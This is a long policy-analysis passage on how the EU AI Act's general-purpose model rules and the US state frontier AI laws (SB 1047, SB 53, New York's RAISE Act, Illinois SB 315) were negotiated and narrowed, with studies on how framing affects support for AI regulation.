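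The three governments gained most from the changes for ordinary models. Developers of these models no longer had to evaluate them under standard protocols, and open-source developers, including Mistral, had even fewer duties. Developers could also use codes of practice to show that they complied with the law. Parliament secured binding duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for the most capable. The December draft also favored Parliament on who would update the threshold. It used delegated acts instead of the November draft's implementing acts, which the Council preferred because they give member states more say. Spain had told member states in November that it would have to make some concessions to Parliament on this.

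Nobody won outside audits. They were in the October plan and gone by 28 November.

### Choosing 10^25

*Regulating Foundation Models* reports that negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. It traces the idea of regulating by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and the idea of setting an exact figure to the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The 28 November draft set the threshold at 10^26, the same figure as in that paper and in President Biden's order, signed four weeks earlier. Eight days later the threshold was 10^25. The drafts do not record who asked for the change.

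The lower threshold covers much smaller training runs. A model with a trillion parameters crosses 10^25 after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, a tenth of the tokens it needs to cross 10^26.

A model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of business users.

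Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, found the general criteria vague and the compute figure overly precise. They suspected that legislators had at some point stopped considering technical details and simply given officials a way to start investigating the largest models. This seems about right as a description of what negotiators could agree on within weeks, but it is weaker as a criticism of the result, since the Commission can change the figure without a new law.

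The cost would fall mainly on foreign companies. Zenner lists eleven models that he thought would probably have been designated as systemic in 2023, none of which came from a company based in an EU member state. That may have made the stricter duties easier to accept, although Germany, France and Italy were also thinking about what their own companies might build later.

The negotiators settled the model rules in the first 22 hours of the final talks, before they agreed on police use of facial recognition. Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Another of its reports, *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, described the outcome as close to the Commission's compromise. Both descriptions are defensible because Parliament succeeded in making the duties law, but most of their content came from the Commission's text.

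Every provider of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May.

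### What ChatGPT changed

In her 2017 book, Nicole Herweg applies the framework's two couplings to EU policy-making. Agenda coupling gets an issue onto the EU's agenda, and decision coupling gets its institutions to adopt a particular text.

For the AI Act as a whole, agenda coupling ended in April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal. The proposal did not include general-purpose models, which reached the agenda only after negotiations had begun, between the August 2021 consultation and the French draft of May 2022. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* is undated, but it calls the question "hotly debated" and lists GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion among the well-known systems of recent months, without mentioning ChatGPT.

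Specialists had an objection, the bill was open for amendment, and a new Council presidency took over the drafting on a date fixed years in advance. This step does not seem to have required a crisis or an election.

ChatGPT arrived during decision coupling, and the text changed most after its release. In December 2022 the Council wanted duties that applied only when a model could be put to high-risk use, and developers could avoid them by ruling out such uses in their instructions. The text agreed a year later covered the models themselves, had a separate category for systemic risk and created an office to supervise them. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have passed something close to the Council's version, because the main elements of that version were already in the French draft six months before the release.

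ChatGPT's release does not explain everything that happened in 2023. More capable models followed it, researchers published their proposals for frontier regulation in July, and Biden signed his executive order on AI in October. Uuk's claim that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" is plausible for Parliament, but it explains less about the compute threshold, which negotiators took from research done after ChatGPT came out.

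Adding rules for models to a bill already under way saved time. The duties Parliament proposed for foundation models took about 13 months to go from its June 2023 vote to publication in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act itself took 39 months from proposal to publication, and a separate law on models would have had to start with a new Commission proposal. France, Germany and Italy could also have blocked a separate law with the support of one more government, without losing anything they wanted. Because the model rules were part of the AI Act, refusing to compromise on them put the whole Act at risk, for the three governments as well as for Parliament.

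Adding rules late also has drawbacks. The Commission had assessed the likely effects of its draft, which contained no duties for general-purpose models. Zenner notes that EU guidelines call for a new assessment when the Council or Parliament makes substantial amendments, and he blames some of the Act's overlaps with other laws on disregard for those guidelines.

### Two studies of how Europeans talked about AI

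ChatGPT might also have changed how policymakers talked about AI. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied how EU policy documents and media articles discussed AI risks around the time of ChatGPT's release and the introduction of the AI Act. Using computer analysis of the language and close reading, it found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power across regions, education, and risks that occur at scale.

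Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives, the stories texts tell about who acts, who benefits and what should be done, only in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, describes a stable narrative in which capable actors can govern AI effectively and coordinated regulation is the way to do it. The release of ChatGPT had little effect on this narrative.

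The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kajava and colleagues examined which risks people discussed in a mixture of official and media texts, while Goldmann and Plümer examined the form of the story told in one institution. A member of Parliament could start to worry about risks at scale and still tell the same story about what regulation can achieve.

Parliament's narrative stayed stable while its legal position changed greatly over the same years, which suggests that it applied an existing belief in regulation to general-purpose models. However, neither study can show why members voted for Article 28b, and formal documents may leave out changes that were obvious in private meetings.

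### After adoption

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped draft, came out on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

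Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In the United States, a comparable power to halt models was still dormant in autumn 2026.

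Most of the duties in the Act's original core, which covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

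The Omnibus also came to include other proposals. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) was still seeking flexibility from member states on new prohibitions and on how to divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities when one company provides both a model and the system built on it. The final law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk duties applies.

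## How US state bills on frontier AI were narrowed until they passed

California's legislators started with SB 1047, a demanding bill that covered only frontier models, whereas the EU had added rules for AI models to a wider bill during negotiations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a much lighter bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and both closely resemble SB 53. All three laws are binding, but only California's has come into force so far.

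### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity measures and a way to shut the whole system down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The developer would then have had to assess the finished model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

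A developer whose model caused deaths, injuries or property damage could also have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The shutdown requirement was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and went well beyond anything the EU's negotiators had considered. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said after the veto that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Both chambers of the legislature had nevertheless passed it, so only the governor could still block it.

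### What the governor objected to

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

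Newsom did not mention the shutdown requirement, the audits or the liability for harm in his veto message, yet the legislature removed all three. It kept the kind of targeting he had criticized. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not distinguish between high-risk and basic uses. It reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

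If Governor Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, its crude threshold, had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. More likely, he accepted a crude threshold in SB 53 because companies above it only had to publish documents and report incidents. The burden on the industry probably worried him more than his explanation of the SB 1047 veto suggests. He began that veto message by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

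### An expert report that both sides quoted

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommends that companies publish how they assess and manage risks, that whistleblowers and outside evaluators have legal protection, and that developers report harm that occurs after release.

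The advice Newsom had requested gave legislators something to put in place of SB 1047's prohibitions, and he would have found it awkward to reject a bill based on it. He had also said in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", which left their content open. This fits Øvald's view that the promise to act comes first and the bargaining over details later.

Legislators took the general approach of SB 53 from a working group of experts and settled the difficult details by bargaining. Anthropic supported the bill and told the Assembly committee that it applied the group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. CalChamber and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, quoted the group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. The group had reasoned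 that a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. The legislature kept the size test anyway, and it dropped the audits even though the group had emphasized independent evaluation.

### SB 53 grew before it shrank

Wiener's new bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers when it passed the state Senate 37–0. He added safety duties to it later, after the expert report came out.

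A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes further additions by the committee. Developers would need yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, though the bill no longer required them to have that ability. The bill had changed again by early September, after more talks with opponents.

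| | After the July amendments | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
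| Theft of a model's weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of risks from models used inside the company | Published | Summarized confidentially for the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the change in the last row made the bill stricter. The new rule on stolen weights is a large concession, because a thief could copy a frontier model long before anyone got hurt. The penalty fell to $1 million, one percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The trade groups still thought this excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

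Under the final law, large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company decides what to promise and can change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

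Anthropic wrote that these requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. Complying therefore required little change from them. But under the law, competitors could no longer gain an advantage by quietly dropping their safety disclosures, and a company that breaks its own published commitments can now be fined.

### New York copies the shorter version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached its final form. It set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have set for a training run costing $100 million. Earlier versions barred developers from deploying high-risk models, required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers.

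Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. They then passed the agreed changes as a "chapter amendment", a New York practice for revising a bill soon after the governor signs it. CSIS reports that the final law omits all three of those earlier provisions and includes California's $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

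CSIS suggests that the final text of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it after Newsom signed it. There are good reasons to expect such an effect. A company that has written a framework for California can publish the same document in New York at little extra cost, so it has less reason to fight the second law than the first. Drafters can reuse definitions that lawyers on both sides have already debated, and a governor can point to another state where the industry has accepted the same duties.

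### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois's SB 315 used the same template but added a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also proposed starting audits under SB 1047 in 2028.

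TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that the bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The restored audit requirement is weaker than its name suggests. Auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release a risky model. This partly answers TechNet's objection, because auditors don't need a national safety standard to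 compare a company's conduct with its written promises. But nobody has to decide how safe a model must be, so the problem that held back licensing remains unsolved.

Illinois's new law requires incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

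In the comparison below, "dropped" marks a provision of SB 1047 that a later law left out, and "returned" marks one that came back.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | Binding, in force since January 2026 | Binding, in force from January 2027 | Binding, in force from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
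| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, some fine-tuned versions, and computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue. Clusters dropped | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds, with some duties for auditors |
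| Safety plan | Required before training | Published framework; company sets the content | Published framework | Published framework |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Independent audit | Required | Dropped; company discloses its use of outside evaluators | Dropped; disclosure only | Returned: yearly from 2028 |
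| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Liability | For harm caused by the model, as well as for violations | For violations only | For violations only | For violations only |
| Power to block release | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk; Attorney General could go to court | Dropped | Dropped before the final text | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

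The entries on liability describe only what these laws add, and the laws do not stop an injured person from suing under ordinary law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 53 made publication a duty without offering this protection in return.

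### Did moderation get the bills passed?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, an international set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the heaviest approaches made little progress while more moderate ones became law. This accurately describes the outcomes up to June 2026, but six bills cannot show that moderation was the cause. One failed, and three passed or were about to. The other two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending, although the Massachusetts bill is about as light as SB 53. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and a fair test would include the modest ones that died in committee.

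Bills lose controversial provisions before becoming law, so comparing final texts will tend to show that successful bills are moderate, even if they were demanding when introduced.

Changes between versions of a bill are better evidence. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a lighter one by the same senator a year later, and Hochul signed only after securing amendments. Both legislatures had already passed stronger versions, so narrowing the bills did little to win majorities and mattered mainly for getting the governor's signature. Other things also changed in California between the two bills, including the expert report and Anthropic's support, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of lighter duties.

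Illinois is a partial exception, because its law is stricter than the two it copied and met very little resistance. Legislators may have been able to add one costly duty because the rest of the bill cost the large companies almost nothing extra. Anthropic's Mythos model had also alarmed officials that spring, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to it at the signing. Didech had proposed frontier audits in another bill, *HB4705*, which combined them with child protection rules for chatbots.

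According to CSIS, the laws also look alike because the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in most of the negotiations, and legislators in different states coordinated with each other. Bills written by overlapping groups would probably have converged somewhat even if SB 53 had never become law.

### Influence or expertise?

The safety framework at the centre of all three laws began as a company practice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers wrote similar documents. The laws may have built on these documents because the industry steered the legislation, or because legislators borrowed the only method anyone had tried.

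Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence in the United States. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which in this study covers companies' attempts to emphasize certain problems, promote their own standards or frame regulation in ways that suit them. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10 and control over information in nine. Some experts pointed to voluntary company policies, including Anthropic's, as a way to set the agenda for later rules. A former congressional staff member thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to match them.

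The later history of SB 53 fits these remarks well. In its letter, Anthropic made nearly the same argument in more favourable terms, calling the result "a level playing field". However, the interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and recorded experts' beliefs, so they do not measure how much any company changed a bill. The researchers also did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

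The opposing view is that companies supplied knowledge legislators lacked. Few people outside the companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities or decided what to do with the results, and a rule written without the companies' help might have required something impossible. Wei and colleagues accept much of this. They call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and reserve "regulatory capture" for cases where influence produces a policy against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured in this sense.

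The two readings explain different parts of SB 53. Technical knowledge explains the law's basic form and some of the narrower definitions well. TechNet's complaint about missing audit standards also had merit, whatever its motive. But cutting a fine from $10 million to $1 million requires no understanding of machine learning, and bargaining power explains that change better. Existing company practices also may not have been good enough to copy. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

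The industry did not get everything it asked for. Trade associations kept objecting to SB 53 after Anthropic endorsed it, and TechNet lost the argument over audits in Illinois. Industry influence in these states often came from the two or three frontier developers willing to support a law.

### Pressure from Washington

While the states were negotiating, Congress and the White House were trying to preempt their laws, that is, to override them with federal law. Preemption would have made the states' bargains worthless to both sides.

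In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. That month, President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further restrictions on funding. The order binds federal agencies but cannot cancel state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a light national framework that would override state laws. As of June 2026, federal preemption was still dormant.

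These threats did not stop the states. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act while Congress was debating the moratorium, and Hochul signed it the same month as the executive order. But the threats may have affected what the laws contain. The main public argument for preemption is that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules, and states can weaken that argument by passing nearly the same law. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. OpenAI preferred a federal law, but its representative told an Illinois committee that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel".

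California had also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 lets a state agency accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. It also preempts local rules on frontier models, although California was opposing federal preemption of its own rules.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft combined the core duties from the state laws with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause. The draft also borrowed a model for independent verification from Virginia and Connecticut. Some members of Congress were now proposing to adopt rules the states had already tested while suspending the states' power to go beyond them.

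### Colorado bargains after enactment

Colorado shows that a law enacted before legislators settle the main disputes can be delayed and then replaced. Its 2024 statute covered AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier models. It imposed a duty of care on companies that develop or use such AI, to protect the people affected from discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. The legislature then repealed and replaced the statute.

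In California, opponents had to win their concessions before Newsom signed the bill, and in New York most of the changes were agreed by the time Hochul signed. Colorado's delayed start date let supporters claim a law immediately, but it gave opponents two more legislative sessions to undo it. The law's duties had not yet taken effect, so repealing it took away no protection people already had.

The Illinois audits face the same risk. Pritzker signed the law almost 18 months before the first audit duties begin, which leaves time for the legislature to weaken them or Congress to preempt them.

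## Which framings make a proposal acceptable

SB 53 placed lighter duties on AI developers than the vetoed SB 1047, and its supporters had a better slogan, "trust but verify". Either could have helped it become law. Such framing seems able to win officials' attention and hold a coalition together. But when a contested AI rule has become law, lighter duties usually explain its adoption better than new framing does.

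Framing can affect whether officials pay attention to an issue, whether they support a particular policy, and whether groups can agree on it for different reasons. Researchers have to measure each effect separately because a state senator might read an email about a wrongful arrest, attend a webinar on facial recognition, and still vote against regulating the technology.

### Ethics in the introductions, innovation in the plans

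In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, analysed 63 federal documents on AI published between 2016 and 2020. The government had collected them on AI.gov, and most came from the executive branch. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they contained. The three frames were innovation (growth and productivity), geopolitics (competition between countries) and ethics (rights, fairness and social harm).

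Innovation appeared in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in only 12 and geopolitics in four. Ethical language was common in introductions and mission statements but rarer where agencies set out what they would do. Just over half of the solutions were of four familiar kinds: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and training for workers.

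Agencies often valued ethics as a means to something else. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias could slow AI adoption. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, although the press had already covered wrongful arrests and biased hiring software.

Schiff uses two of the criteria of survival, technical feasibility and acceptable values, to explain why ethical concerns seldom became concrete proposals. On feasibility, engineers can do something specific about privacy, but the Commerce Department wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to build broader ethical considerations into technical standards. On values, many documents called for retraining workers, but almost none called for a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes.

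His third explanation is that agencies interpret broad instructions in terms of their usual work. For example, the federal road safety agency knows how to regulate vehicle safety but has no obvious way to address inequality. Schiff considers all three explanations provisional and acknowledges that ethics may simply have lacked skilled advocates.

No second coder checked the study's labels, and the study leaves out most hearings, lobbying and private meetings. It is good evidence of what agencies were willing to write, but it cannot show that advocates would have had more success by describing the same proposals differently, because nobody varied the descriptions.

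### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and his colleague Kaylyn Jackson Schiff varied the description in a field experiment in late 2021. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, assigning six versions of the email at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or, as the control, only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics.

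One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to more material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and stories increased it by 34 percent, a difference too small for the researchers to call stories more effective. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), puts the effect of stories at 30 percent. These are relative increases, so if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to 6.7.

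An ethical framing drew as much engagement from legislative offices as an economic competition framing, in both parties. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI legislation.

The experiment provides strong evidence about attention because the researchers assigned the emails at random and observed what offices did. It provides little evidence about support, since the emails did not ask anyone to back a bill and a legislator who opposes regulation has as much reason to attend a webinar as one who favours it. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, when many offices had probably received few emails about AI.

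Outside AI policy, *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested how state legislators responded to messages about public spending on childcare and found that stories could reduce their support for it.

### What changes support for a rule

Most experiments on support for AI rules have used members of the public. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative US sample of 2,142 people positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology. This is fairly direct evidence that framing can change what people want the government to do, although the study concerned environmental effects rather than dangerous models.

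*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random. People generally preferred safety to innovation as a proposal's aim, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. Only the first of these comparisons comes close to testing a framing, because the other two change who makes or enforces the rules. The preference for safety was strongest among people who already saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. A safety framing may therefore be least effective with people who don't already hold these views, whom advocates most need to persuade.

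Catastrophic risk has done poorly as an opening message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk, which includes human extinction, came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't connect stories of extinction to their own lives. But the paper measured mobilization, and someone who would join a campaign to protect children from chatbots may have no opinion on audits of frontier developers.

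A consultancy's focus groups suggest that the order of the argument matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions. The message that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and people who react well to a message may not support a particular rule. Still, the result is compatible with the weak performance of existential risk as a framing, because these listeners heard about familiar harms first.

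Polls are less useful for isolating the effect of framing, because the policy often changes along with the wording. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged from 78 percent for the most popular "framing" to 59 percent for the least popular, national-security testing of the most capable models.

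But a mandatory standard and a government test are different instruments. AI Policy Institute (2026) also told respondents that the government was already running the tests with major companies, and that the tests would focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers. The 19-point gap could come from the instrument, the security language or the alternatives offered.

Polls on China suggest that people can value American leadership in AI and still put safety first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that voters consistently chose regulation when asked to weigh it against America's lead. These results are compatible because RAND asked people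 to rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10, which did not require them to give anything up.

In an earlier survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an arms race barely changed what people wanted, but one, about the risks of such a race, reduced support for more military investment in AI by 27 percent.

None of these experiments and polls measured how legislators vote. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied political elites much less than the public. Public attitudes are a poor substitute for evidence about legislators. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent of voters, including 83 percent of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws that don't require one.

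### Six framings in use

Advocates and opponents of AI rules both cite competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the same idea in an essay against AI safety regulation.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network drew the opposite conclusion at a meeting with members of Congress, warning that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute similarly asked the House committee on China for "decisive congressional action" against Chinese efforts to illicitly acquire American AI capabilities. Concern about China therefore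 does little to predict which rules a politician will support.

Opponents of regulation also present themselves as protecting innovation. Thierer (2025), a policy analyst, told a House hearing that Europe had "decimated" its digital sector through over-regulation. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing many different state rules. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months, and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, President Trump made a similar case in his December order, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (WLF, 2026). WLF, a legal foundation, thinks federal preemption will still require a compromise between the parties.

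The table gives one instrument for each framing.

| Framing | Instrument | Who used the framing | What became of the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Compute reporting | The Biden administration | Binding until Trump revoked the order in January 2025; dormant since |
| Competition with China | Government review of frontier models before release | President Trump, as a reason not to sign the first version | Adopted in June 2026, voluntary, with reviews cut from 90 days to 30 |
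| Transparency ("trust but verify") | Published safety frameworks | Newsom's expert group, and Anthropic in support of SB 53 | Binding, in force in California since January 2026 |
| Protection of children and consumers | Safeguards for companion chatbots, in California's SB 243 | State senator Steve Padilla | Binding, in force since January 2026 |
| Protection of innovation | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Thierer and other critics of state regulation | Removed by the Senate, 99 votes to 1; dormant |
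| Catastrophic risk | A compulsory ability to shut models down, in SB 1047 | State senator Scott Wiener | Vetoed in 2024; dormant in California |

Each framing came with a different instrument, so the table cannot show which framing works best. Proposals framed around transparency or national security required developers to supply information, which they could do without delaying a release. Proposals framed around catastrophic risk required developers to be able to shut a model down. Developers would still have objected to the shutdown requirement if Wiener had called it a transparency measure.

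A framing's appeal also depends on the audience. National-security testing was the least popular form of oversight in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but it is the one the Trump administration adopted. Its officials had rejected most AI regulation, and a security rationale let them act without appearing to change their minds.

### One rule, several reasons

People can also support the same rule without agreeing on a framing. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea from constitutional law. Participants agree on what to do and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. For example, governments with incompatible philosophies accepted a common list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

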